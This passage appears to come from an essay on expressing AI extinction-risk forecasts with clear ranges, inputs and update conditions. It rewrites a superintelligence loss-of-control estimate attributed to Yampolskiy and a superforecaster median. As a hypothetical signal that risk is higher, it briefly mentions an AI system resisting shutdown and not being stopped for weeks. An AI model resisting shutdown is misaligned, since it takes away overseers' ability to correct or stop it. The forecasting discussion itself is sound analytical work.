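> If people build superintelligence and keep it running without finding a much better way to control it, the chance that it kills everyone within 100 years is between about 50% and 97%. All the inputs are judgements: a yearly risk of 1% to 5%, a 5% to 20% chance that the argument is wrong, and a 10% to 50% risk over the century if the argument is wrong. The estimate would fall if people reliably corrected AI systems more capable than themselves for many years, and rise if they repeatedly failed to regain control of weaker systems.

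The numbers are examples, and Yampolskiy would have to supply his own. The deadline causes much of the drop at the lower end, because a yearly risk of 1% adds up to only 63% over a century. Even 50% would be more than enough to support his view that nobody should build such a system.

The median superforecaster's 0.38% has a clear event and date, but its second digit means little when resampling the same forecasters gives anything from 0.10% to 0.75%. A better version would be:

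> AI has roughly a 0.1% to 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, allowing for whatever precautions people take. This is the median judgement of 88 superforecasters in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and doesn't come from a model or a record of similar events. The range reflects who took part and doesn't account for the chance that they were all wrong. The estimate would rise if progress towards powerful AI were faster than they expected, or if a system resisted shutdown outside a test and could not be stopped for weeks. It would fall after decades of highly capable AI without a serious loss of control.

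A version for 2026 should probably have a higher range, because faster progress has already happened. If the superforecasters hadn't already allowed for being wrong, applying the same doubts as in the rewrite of Yampolskiy's claim would give a range of about 1% to 10%.
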